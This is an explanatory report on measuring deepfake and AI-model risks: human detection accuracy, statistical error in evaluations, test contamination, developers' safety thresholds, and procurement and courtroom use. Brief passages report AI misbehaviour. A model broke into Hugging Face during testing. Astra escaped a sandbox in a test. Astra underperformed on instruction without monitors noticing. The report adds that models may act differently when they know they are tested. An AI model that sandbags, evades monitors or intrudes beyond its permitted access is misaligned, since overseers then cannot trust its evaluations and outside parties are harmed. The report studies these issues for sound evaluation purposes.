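The meta-analyses suggest that people detect deepfakes more accurately when they have help. In the 56-paper review, average accuracy was 65.1 percent in experiments that tried to improve detection, compared with 55.5 percent overall. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2 percent accuracy in such experiments with faces. But besides training, the larger review counts AI assistance and artificially exaggerated flaws in the fakes, which a person taking a phone call doesn't have. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, describes the results of attempts to help people as mixed.

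Practice with feedback may improve accuracy slightly. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after every clip, players were 67 percent accurate in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds were 71 percent accurate. But most players had left by round 50, and those who stayed may have been better from the start.

A general warning can look effective without helping people tell fakes from genuine media. Suppose it raises the share of fakes that people call fake from 50 to 65 percent, and the share of genuine items they call fake from 30 to 45 percent. Results for the fakes alone would show a gain of 15 points, but accuracy would stay at 60 percent and d′ at about 0.5. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites research suggesting that warnings can make people more likely to reject genuine clips but no better at spotting fakes.

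This loss of trust helps anyone who wants to dismiss a real recording. CSIS notes that both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas have often called genuine content fake. Every test of training or warnings should therefore include genuine items and report how many of them people judge to be fake.

A label on a particular fake works differently, because it tells people that this item is fake. It could have the opposite side effect if people assume that anything without a label is real. To check for this, researchers would need to show some unlabeled fakes alongside the labeled ones.

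### Harm that detection tests miss

In the ministry example, a clerk could believe the caller and still not pay. Conversely, Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people complied with scam calls despite saying they were suspicious.

*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments on credibility, emotions and willingness to share, and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Willingness to share is closer to behavior than a judgment of real or fake, but it is still only a stated intention. *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age*, from Toronto Metropolitan University, describes a more realistic experiment, in which deepfakes of Barack Obama and the US official Dr. Oz on a mock social network urge viewers to click a link and make a small payment. Only some viewers see a disclaimer, so researchers can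 measure whether it changes what people do.

Detection tests also don't measure the harm from sexual deepfakes, which, like the Grok images, can hurt victims without fooling anyone. CSIS reports that nonconsensual intimate material made up 96 percent of synthetic videos online in 2019. The harm can include humiliation, harassment and blackmail. To measure it, researchers would have to ask victims what happened to them and track how far the material spreads and how quickly platforms remove it.

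### The estimate of eight million deepfakes

The UK government says eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from half a million in 2023, but gives no source or method for these figures. It describes deepfakes as fake video, images or audio made with AI, but doesn't explain whether the figures cover Britain or the world, which platforms they include, or whether they count each share of the same video separately.

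The numbers look more like a projection than a count. The World Economic Forum's *People Think Deepfake Faces Look More Real Than Genuine Photos* puts the growth of deepfake photos and videos online at a doubling every six months. Two years contain four such doublings, and

500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000

Round numbers that fit a popular growth rate so neatly are suspicious, though the exact match doesn't prove that somebody calculated the 2025 figure that way.

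The total also looks low if it includes images. At the rate reported for Grok's sexualized images, three million in 11 days, one chatbot would produce eight million in about a month, although users may not have shared them all. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports a much broader estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. "Fake" may cover much more than deepfakes, so one estimate can't be used to check the other. The government's figure is reasonable evidence that officials expect rapid growth, but it isn't a sound basis for calculating the growth rate or the number of victims.

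A better estimate would start with a random sample of posts from named platforms. Researchers could run a detector on the sample and correct for its errors:

Share of fakes = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a detector flags 6 percent of posts, catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine posts, the estimated share of fake posts is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3 percent. If the false positive rate is actually 5.5 percent, the estimate falls by half, to about 0.7 percent. Researchers would therefore have to measure the detector's false positive rate very precisely on the same kinds of post, or trace the origin of a large random sample of posts by hand.

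## Error bars, and keeping a test valid as models change

Every error rate and score in an AI test comes from a limited number of items, and different items would have given a somewhat different figure. Testers can usually calculate the likely size of this difference. Predicting how quickly a score will go out of date is harder, but they can design a test so that they notice when it does.

### Sampling error

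Suppose a model solves 40 of 50 coding problems, a score of 80 percent. If the problems are a random sample of those the tester cares about, the standard error, which measures how far such scores typically fall from the true rate, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

where p is the score and n is the number of problems. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or roughly 11 points, so it runs from 69 to 91 percent. If the tester repeated the exercise many times with new problems, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems, and a margin of 1 point would take more than 6,000.

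The formula fails when a score is close to 0 or 100 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would also complete all 12 about one time in 20. When a test of n items produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A detector with no false alarms on 200 genuine recordings could therefore have a false positive rate of 1.5 percent, or 1,500 false alarms per 100,000.

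The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a February 2026 report, AI 800-3, that distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. If a model always solves the same 40 problems and always fails the other 10, its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 11 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Attackers don't restrict themselves to a benchmark's problems, so security conclusions usually need generalized accuracy and its wider interval.

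### Repeated runs and related items

A model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, notes that answers vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analyzing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

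Running each problem several times reduces this noise. With n problems and K runs of each, the standard error is

√((B + W / K) / n)

where B is the variance in the model's success rate between problems, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. For a score of 80 percent, B and W add up to 0.16. The table shows the margin of error, in points, for 50 problems.

| Main source of variation | 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
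|---|---|---|---|
| Problems (B = 0.12, W = 0.04) | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Runs (B = 0.04, W = 0.12) | 11.1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

In the first case, a tester with money to spare should add problems, because extra runs achieve almost nothing. In the second, extra runs are worth paying for. NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. Results varied more from question to question on word problems about small tables, and more between runs of the same question when models judged whether arguments were logically valid.

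NIST separated the two sources with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates both each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but depends on more assumptions. The difficulty estimates also showed that, on one science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 AI models.

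A common mistake is to treat 10 runs of 50 problems as 500 separate results. In the first row of the table, this would give a margin of 3.5 points instead of 9.8. If every run gave the same results, the margin would be too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. *evalci* reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those testers usually publish.

Related items cause the same problem. NIST's text pilot had four human summaries of each of its 45 topics. A detector that wrongly flags one summary may be more likely to flag the others on that topic, because they share names and vocabulary. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

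1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for items that always get the same result. If ρ were 0.5, the variance would be 2.5 times as large, and the 180 human summaries would carry only as much information as 72 unrelated ones. For a false positive rate of 10 percent, the margin would grow from 4.4 to 6.9 points. The last test set also had about 33 AI summaries per topic, so even a correlation of 0.1 would make its 1,503 AI summaries worth only about 350 unrelated ones. More summaries of the same topics would barely help, but more topics would.

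When the formulas become too complicated, testers can resample their data. They draw whole clusters at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that appear in several paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical AI evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. An interval labeled 95 percent would then contain the true value only about 57 to 76 percent of the time.

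### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose that, on the same 200 problems, model A solves 160 and model B solves 150. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of 8.2, so it could easily be chance. But this calculation ignores which problems each model solved, which the tester also knows.

| | B solves it | B fails it |
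|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 145 | 15 |
| A fails it | 5 | 35 |

The models had the same result on 180 problems, and those tell the tester nothing about which model is better. Only the other 20 do. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.10 − 0.05²) / 200) ≈ 0.022

where 0.10 is the share of problems that only one model solved and 0.05 is the difference between the scores. The margin falls to 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 and no longer includes zero.

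Readers can't do this calculation from two overall scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore suggests publishing the score difference for each pair of models, its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Publishing each model's result on every item would let readers calculate all of these themselves.

A tester can check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself, so that any difference must be noise. If the procedure finds a "significant" difference in far more than 5 percent of these null tests, its error bars are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, and the earlier method it adapts also used cases with a known difference to check that the method could find it.

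### One team's 92 submissions

The text pilot shows how pooled results can mislead even when each score is correct. The busiest team in the last round had submitted more sets of detector scores with each round, according to the appendix by Iyer and colleagues.

| Detector round | All submissions | From that team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 2 | 137 | 47 | 34% |
| 3 | 161 | 92 | 57% |

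Any figure that pools the last round's submissions therefore mainly reflects one team's results. Suppose that team's detectors won 80 percent of their contests, and the detectors from the five other teams and NIST's baseline won 60 percent. The average over submissions would be about 71 percent, but the average over the seven participants would be about 63 percent.

This further weakens the evidence that detectors improved, because the comparison of AUCs between rounds pooled all the submissions. Iyer and colleagues left the analysis of individual submissions to a later publication. A more convincing comparison would take one detector per round from each team that stayed for all three rounds, and score them all on the same new texts.

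A team that submits many times also has more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose a team submits 92 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, to a test with 100 items. The standard error of each score is 4 percentage points, and the highest of 92 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the best version would score about 90 percent. The effect would be smaller in practice because versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, but it would grow if the team could see its scores and adjust the next version to suit the test.

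More submissions didn't bring more success in the pilot. Iyer and colleagues list 41 pairings in which a detector was nearly perfect. The team with 92 submissions accounts for seven of them, while another team accounts for 26 with its only submission of the round. To keep a team from winning by luck because it submitted many times, organizers can have each team name its main submission in advance or test the winner again on new items.

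### Why scores age

An error bar describes a test on the day it was run, and a precise score can still be badly wrong a year later. One reason is contamination, which made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's items have leaked into a model's training data. If the model gets all of those right and 60 percent of the others, it scores 68 percent. A larger benchmark with the same share of leaked items would narrow the interval around 68 percent, but it would not bring the score closer to the 60 percent the model gets on items it hasn't seen.

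A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Faulty items can cause saturation well below 100 percent, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. A test that is too hard also fails to separate models, because they all score close to zero.

Open detectors' poor results on Deepfake-Eval-2024 showed that detectors can fail on new generators. People can also study a detector to evade it. For example, a gang could try out its voice clones on the detector and send only those that pass.

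Developers also adapt to tests, often without meaning to cheat. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it their target. A company that picks model versions by their scores on a coding benchmark will gradually fit the model to that benchmark.

### Keeping a test current

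No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | What it guards against | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed items | Contamination | Outsiders can't look for faulty items |
| Fresh items | Contamination and saturation | Experts must write and check them, and their difficulty may change |
| Held-out generators | Detectors that recognize only familiar generators | Each generator is unfamiliar only once |
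| Repeated adversarial rounds | Opponents who adapt | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Anchor items, kept from one version to the next | Mistaking a harder or easier test for a change in ability | The anchors can leak |

In July 2026, NIST began a program of sealed tests called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that researchers can contribute unpublished data and tasks, which NIST will use to test leading models. Developers can also submit models. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it will reveal little about deepfakes or hacking.

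Sealing is less secure for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because every test sends the questions there and the tester has to trust the developer not to keep them. Sealing also hides mistakes in the test. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. A reasonable compromise is to divide the items at random and publish one half for readers to inspect. A model that scores 85 percent on the public half but 70 percent on the private half has probably seen the public items, provided the gap is larger than chance would explain.

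Fresh items make scores from different years harder to compare. Suppose an older model scored 60 percent on last year's test and a newer model scores 60 percent on the new items in this year's. The newer model may still be better, because the new items may be harder. A tester can find out by comparing the two models' scores on anchor items, which appear in both tests, especially if the tester can also run the older model on the new items.

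| | 100 anchor items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 45% |
| Newer model | 75% | 60% |

Both models score lower on the new items than on the anchors, so the new items are harder. The newer model leads by 15 points on both sets, so progress has continued. If it had scored 90 percent on the anchors and 60 percent on the new items, its lead would have been 30 points on the anchors but still 15 on the new items, and the tester would suspect that the anchors had leaked.

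A small set of anchors gives only a rough link. If the newer model solves 25 of 100 anchors that the older one missed, and misses 10 that the older one solved, its 15-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points. Keeping more anchors narrows the margin but leaves less room for fresh items. Testers also need to keep the older models, which is easy with downloaded weights but may be impossible once a company withdraws a model from its service.

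The 104 summaries from the text pilot's first round reappeared later, but they would have made poor anchors because the teams already had copies. The sealed containers in the 2026 text challenge let NIST reuse items more safely and run old detectors against new generators at any time.

### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing effort to bring out what a model can do. A weak set-up makes a model look less capable than it is. Adjusting the prompts on the same items that produce the final score inflates that score, and the international network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation.

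The guide recommends dividing the items into separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On a benchmark of 50 problems, the final set would have only 10 to 15, and the margin around a score of 80 percent would be 20 to 25 points. The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb and says that a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. A tester with a small benchmark might do better to tune on a different benchmark of the same type and keep every problem for the final test.

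A report should at least list the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the time the testers spent on tuning. A single score still leaves out a lot, as in this invented example.

| Budget per task | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 35% |
| $10 | 40% | 45% |
| $100 | 60% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 52% |

A tester who spent $10 per task would rank B first, but a well-funded attacker would choose A. The curve also shows whether the tester stopped too soon. B's curve has almost leveled off, so 52 percent is probably close to its limit with these tools. A's is still rising at $1,000, so 80 percent is a minimum. The UK AI Security Institute found curves like A's when it tested models on simulated networks.

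The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Two companies may offer the same model with different limits on the length of its input, or store its weights less precisely to save money. The guide advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large gap. For comparisons between models, it recommends always using the same grading rules but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. In that case, testers need to put similar effort into each model, because a week of tuning for one and an hour for the other could easily decide which scores higher.

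Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, whether or not they mention it.

### Current guidance

NIST's main advice on benchmarks is still AI 800-2, a draft that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators publish standard errors or confidence intervals and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. The draft also describes the decision whether to allow internet access as especially important, because a model may look up the answers.

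In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that the draft gives too little weight to reliability. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They use five per task themselves. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also recommend testing each task with reworded instructions, because a model may fail when the same request is worded differently.

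Their argument is strong for anyone who plans to depend on a model, such as an agency that wants AI to repair its software. Unreliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying, so poor reliability is weak evidence that a model is safe. Repeated runs are useful in both cases because they show which tasks a model always fails and which it sometimes completes.

The network's guide builds on AI 800-2 and gives more detail on elicitation. It was the network's first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents and uplift trials, which are among the most important security tests. NIST has begun to fill part of this gap with a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super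 intelligence. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

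## Using the results to make a decision

A developer about to release a model needs to know what the model could help an attacker do and how well its safeguards hold. A bank choosing a deepfake detector needs to know the detector's error rates on the bank's own phone calls. A court with one disputed recording needs to know how much a detector's score should change its view of whether the recording is genuine.

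### Releasing a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. All three have thresholds for biological weapons, but they differ on the subjects below.

| Developer | Hacking | Persuasion | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold in its main policy; a separate framework for California law covers it | Usage policy | Usage policy |
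| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" thresholds | Usage rules, and monitoring after release | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | One critical level | One critical level, still exploratory | No separate level |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most specific hacking thresholds. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

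In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI relied on Astra's scores on the original and rebuilt versions of ExploitBench, and on tests in which experts had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the machine, and it turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

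OpenAI released the model two days after announcing this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger refusals and monitoring among the added protections, and the company at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The framework allows the release because its thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs, not whether the company may release it. The decision therefore depends on how good the safeguards have to be, but the framework's standard, "sufficiently minimized," has no number attached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the framework doesn't set a level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment. Without a required level, outsiders can't tell whether Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate passed or narrowly failed.

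The same critique called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. Astra reached Critical less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits its systems. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

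Low scores may also become harder to trust. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI sensibly treats a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of ability. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

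Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for hacking when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches that level. The faster models improve, the wider the gap between the two should be. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A developer that retests every six months should therefore expect that length to grow by a factor of about 2^(6/4.7), or 2.4, between tests. If it put the critical level at 40-hour tasks, it should set its alert threshold at 16 or 17 hours.

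Google also considers other companies' releases, and may judge that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version, calls that version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

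Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. To keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and separate legal documents. The policy has no threshold for hacking, but Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then can't know in advance which test result would make it act. Applying a threshold also takes judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

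### Why persuasion and deepfakes get less attention

OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and relies instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its newer governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk but has no tiers for it, because the company thinks monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing before release.

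Google DeepMind (2025) disagrees and announced a critical level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation is new. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model because, in its view, the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. It then measured changes in their attitudes and behavior.

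In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion had little effect because the subject seldom came up, which gives OpenAI's position some support. How far a message spreads is also easier to observe after release. But a company can monitor only its own service, and a scammer may use the model's script on the telephone. Monitoring also starts after the public has the model. A developer could monitor use after release and also run a randomized trial beforehand to see whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

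None of the three frameworks has a threshold for deepfakes, probably in part because of the scale of harm they address. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The deepfake fraud against Arup cost $25 million, a fortieth of that amount. A thousand such frauds would cost $25 billion, but none would qualify on its own. Google's manipulation level concerns people who interact with the model, so it is a poor fit for a fake video that someone posts elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) lists deepfakes under societal resilience in its policy agenda, separately from frontier model safety.

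For an image or video generator, the release decision depends mostly on usage policies. The most useful evidence would be how often the generator produces a recognizable real person after several reworded requests, and how often its watermark survives ordinary editing.

### Buying a detector

A buyer can check four things before signing a contract:

- The buyer has tested the detector on its own media, including genuine items likely to cause false alarms, and has not given the vendor the files.
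- The test report gives both error rates at the threshold the buyer will use, with the number of items behind each.
- The contract has an update schedule and requires a retest after each update, because new scores may not suit the old threshold.
- A named person or procedure takes over when the tool cannot tell.

Results from Britain's planned evaluation framework could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but they can't replace the first check.

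The buyer should also ask what the detector would add to its existing safeguards. Suppose 100 fraudulent callers using cloned voices ask a ministry for money, and calling back on a known number stops 90 of them. A detector that catches 80 percent of clones would stop about eight of the remaining ten, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the callbacks. The ministry would be paying to stop those eight callers, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise an 80 percent detection rate.

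### Accepting a recording as evidence

American courts can admit a recording on fairly little proof. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is genuine, and a witness who knows the speaker may identify the voice. Voice clones weaken such testimony. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person.

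The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has proposed Rule 707, which would let a judge admit machine output offered without an expert, such as a detector's score, only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee also drafted Rule 901(c), for suspected deepfakes, but kept it in reserve. Under that draft, a party who challenged a recording would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated it. The other party would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. New rules need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress has time to object, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

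The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST consider turning its Guardians of Forensic Evidence program into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. It also recommended that federal agencies that decide cases explore a standard like Rule 901(c). A guideline would help examiners test their tools consistently, and a benchmark would let them compare tools on the same material. NIST describes its 2026 deepfake track as a method for evaluating detectors in forensics, so the track could supply the benchmark, although NIST does not present it as part of the Action Plan.

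A general error rate will seldom settle a dispute over one recording. The examiner needs results for recordings of similar length and quality. Suppose 40 percent of fakes in that group get scores close to the disputed recording's, but only 1 percent of genuine recordings do. The score is then 40 times as likely if the recording is fake. If the other evidence suggested a 1 in 10 chance of a fake, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 40:9, a probability of about 82 percent. The examiner should report the ratio of 40 and leave the starting estimate to the court, because that estimate depends on the rest of the case.

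A score suggesting that a recording is genuine may be much weaker evidence than one suggesting it is fake. If 90 percent of genuine recordings and 30 percent of fakes get such a score, a genuine recording is only three times as likely as a fake to get one. The original file, the phone that made it and a record of who has handled it may be better evidence.

### Who should test, and with what access

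Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the US government needs a permanent, independent ability to evaluate models. Developers now control what testers examine and what the public learns. For example, Anthropic decided who had time to prepare when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Scale wants the government to choose the risks and interpret the results, and outside evaluators to build and run the tests.

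Scale AI sells evaluations, has worked with leading developers, and has designed tests with CAISI since February 2025, so it would probably benefit from this plan. Its point about developers' control is still sound, but its interest is a reason to question the role it gives to private evaluators, who may not want to upset the developers that hire them. Scale wrote in May that the United States could not evaluate a new Chinese model within days. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models show that CAISI can test models anyone can download, but a Chinese developer that kept its weights private could refuse access.

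CAISI has agreements with five American developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing both before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The UK institute also relies on voluntary arrangements. The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and the institute agreed to a research partnership with Google DeepMind that December.

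A June 2026 executive order asks American companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The testing framework that followed in August concerns hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so it is unlikely to produce much evidence about deepfakes.

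Secrecy makes government results hard to use. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed even the framework's metrics or starting date. Testers have good reason to hide test items, since developers could train on them, but that is no reason to hide the metrics, the number of items or the rule for acting on a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff now report informally to a White House office. This makes publication more important, because outsiders could not otherwise check for political influence.

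Private testers face restrictions too. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails for its evaluation, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, with protocols for conflicts of interest and publication. Working on-site may give outsiders a closer look, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

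Good tests are also expensive. If experts spend 40 hours on each of 100 tasks, at $150 an hour, the tasks cost $600,000 before anyone runs a model. That is 6 percent of CAISI's reported annual budget of $10 million, for one test that may be out of date within a year.

A public body could choose which risks to measure and hold the sealed tests, while an evaluator that sells nothing to the developer repeats some of the tests. Developers could ask both organizations to withhold details that would help an attacker, but should have no veto over the findings.

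### Why one combined score would mislead

Officials can't easily combine the results for text, images, video, code and deepfakes into a single number. The results have different units, and a higher score usually means less risk if it measures a detector's accuracy but more risk if it measures how convincing a generator is.

Putting everything on a common scale doesn't solve this. Suppose model A completes 80 percent of test attacks and moves readers' opinions by 6 points, while model B completes 45 percent and moves opinions by 10. An analyst divides each result by the highest in the group and averages the two. A scores 0.80 and B about 0.78, so A looks more dangerous. The analyst then adds a third model, which completes every attack but moves opinions by only 2 points. A's score falls to 0.70 and B's to about 0.73, so B now looks more dangerous, although neither model has changed.

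In the average, a low score in one area also offsets a high score in another, but a model is no less dangerous to a power company's network because it is bad at persuasion. Taking the highest score, as NIST did in its ARIA pilot, avoids that problem, but one noisy test can then determine the result. Multiplying figures makes sense when they are the probabilities of steps in one attack, as in the ministry example, because the product is the chance of a specific loss.

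### A one-page report

A short report for each decision is more useful than a combined score. The left column below is a template, and the right column fills it in for an invented trial.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision, and who makes it | Whether to buy a voice-clone detector; the ministry's head of finance |
| Concern | A fraud gang imitates a senior official and persuades a clerk to send money |
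| What the test measures | Detection of cloned voices in recorded calls |
| System and date | Detector version 4.2, November 2026 |
| Test material | 4,000 genuine calls; 500 cloned calls, 100 from each of five generators |
| Settings | Flag above 0.92; "cannot tell" from 0.60 to 0.92; staff call back in both cases |
| Genuine calls | 20 flagged (0.5%, 95% interval 0.3 to 0.7%); 240 undecided |
| Cloned calls | 400 flagged (80%, interval 76 to 84% for these five generators); 60 undecided |
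| Weakest result | Newest generator: 40 flagged, 30 undecided, 30 missed |
| Effect in use | About 130 unnecessary callbacks for every 2,000 genuine calls |
| What the test leaves out | Live conversation, other languages, and gangs that try their clones on the detector first |
| Tester and interests | Ministry staff; the vendor had no veto over the report |
| Rule set in advance | Buy if callbacks would cover at least 90% of clones from every generator and at most 10% of genuine calls |
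| Decision and expiry | Do not buy; call back on every request above $5,000; retest in three months |

For a model release, the settings would include the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. For a court, the main result would be the likelihood ratio for the disputed recording.

In the example, the detector flagged or referred 460 of the 500 clones (92 percent), enough to pass a rule based on the total. It failed because it flagged or referred only 70 percent of clones from the newest generator, and a gang could use that generator for every call.
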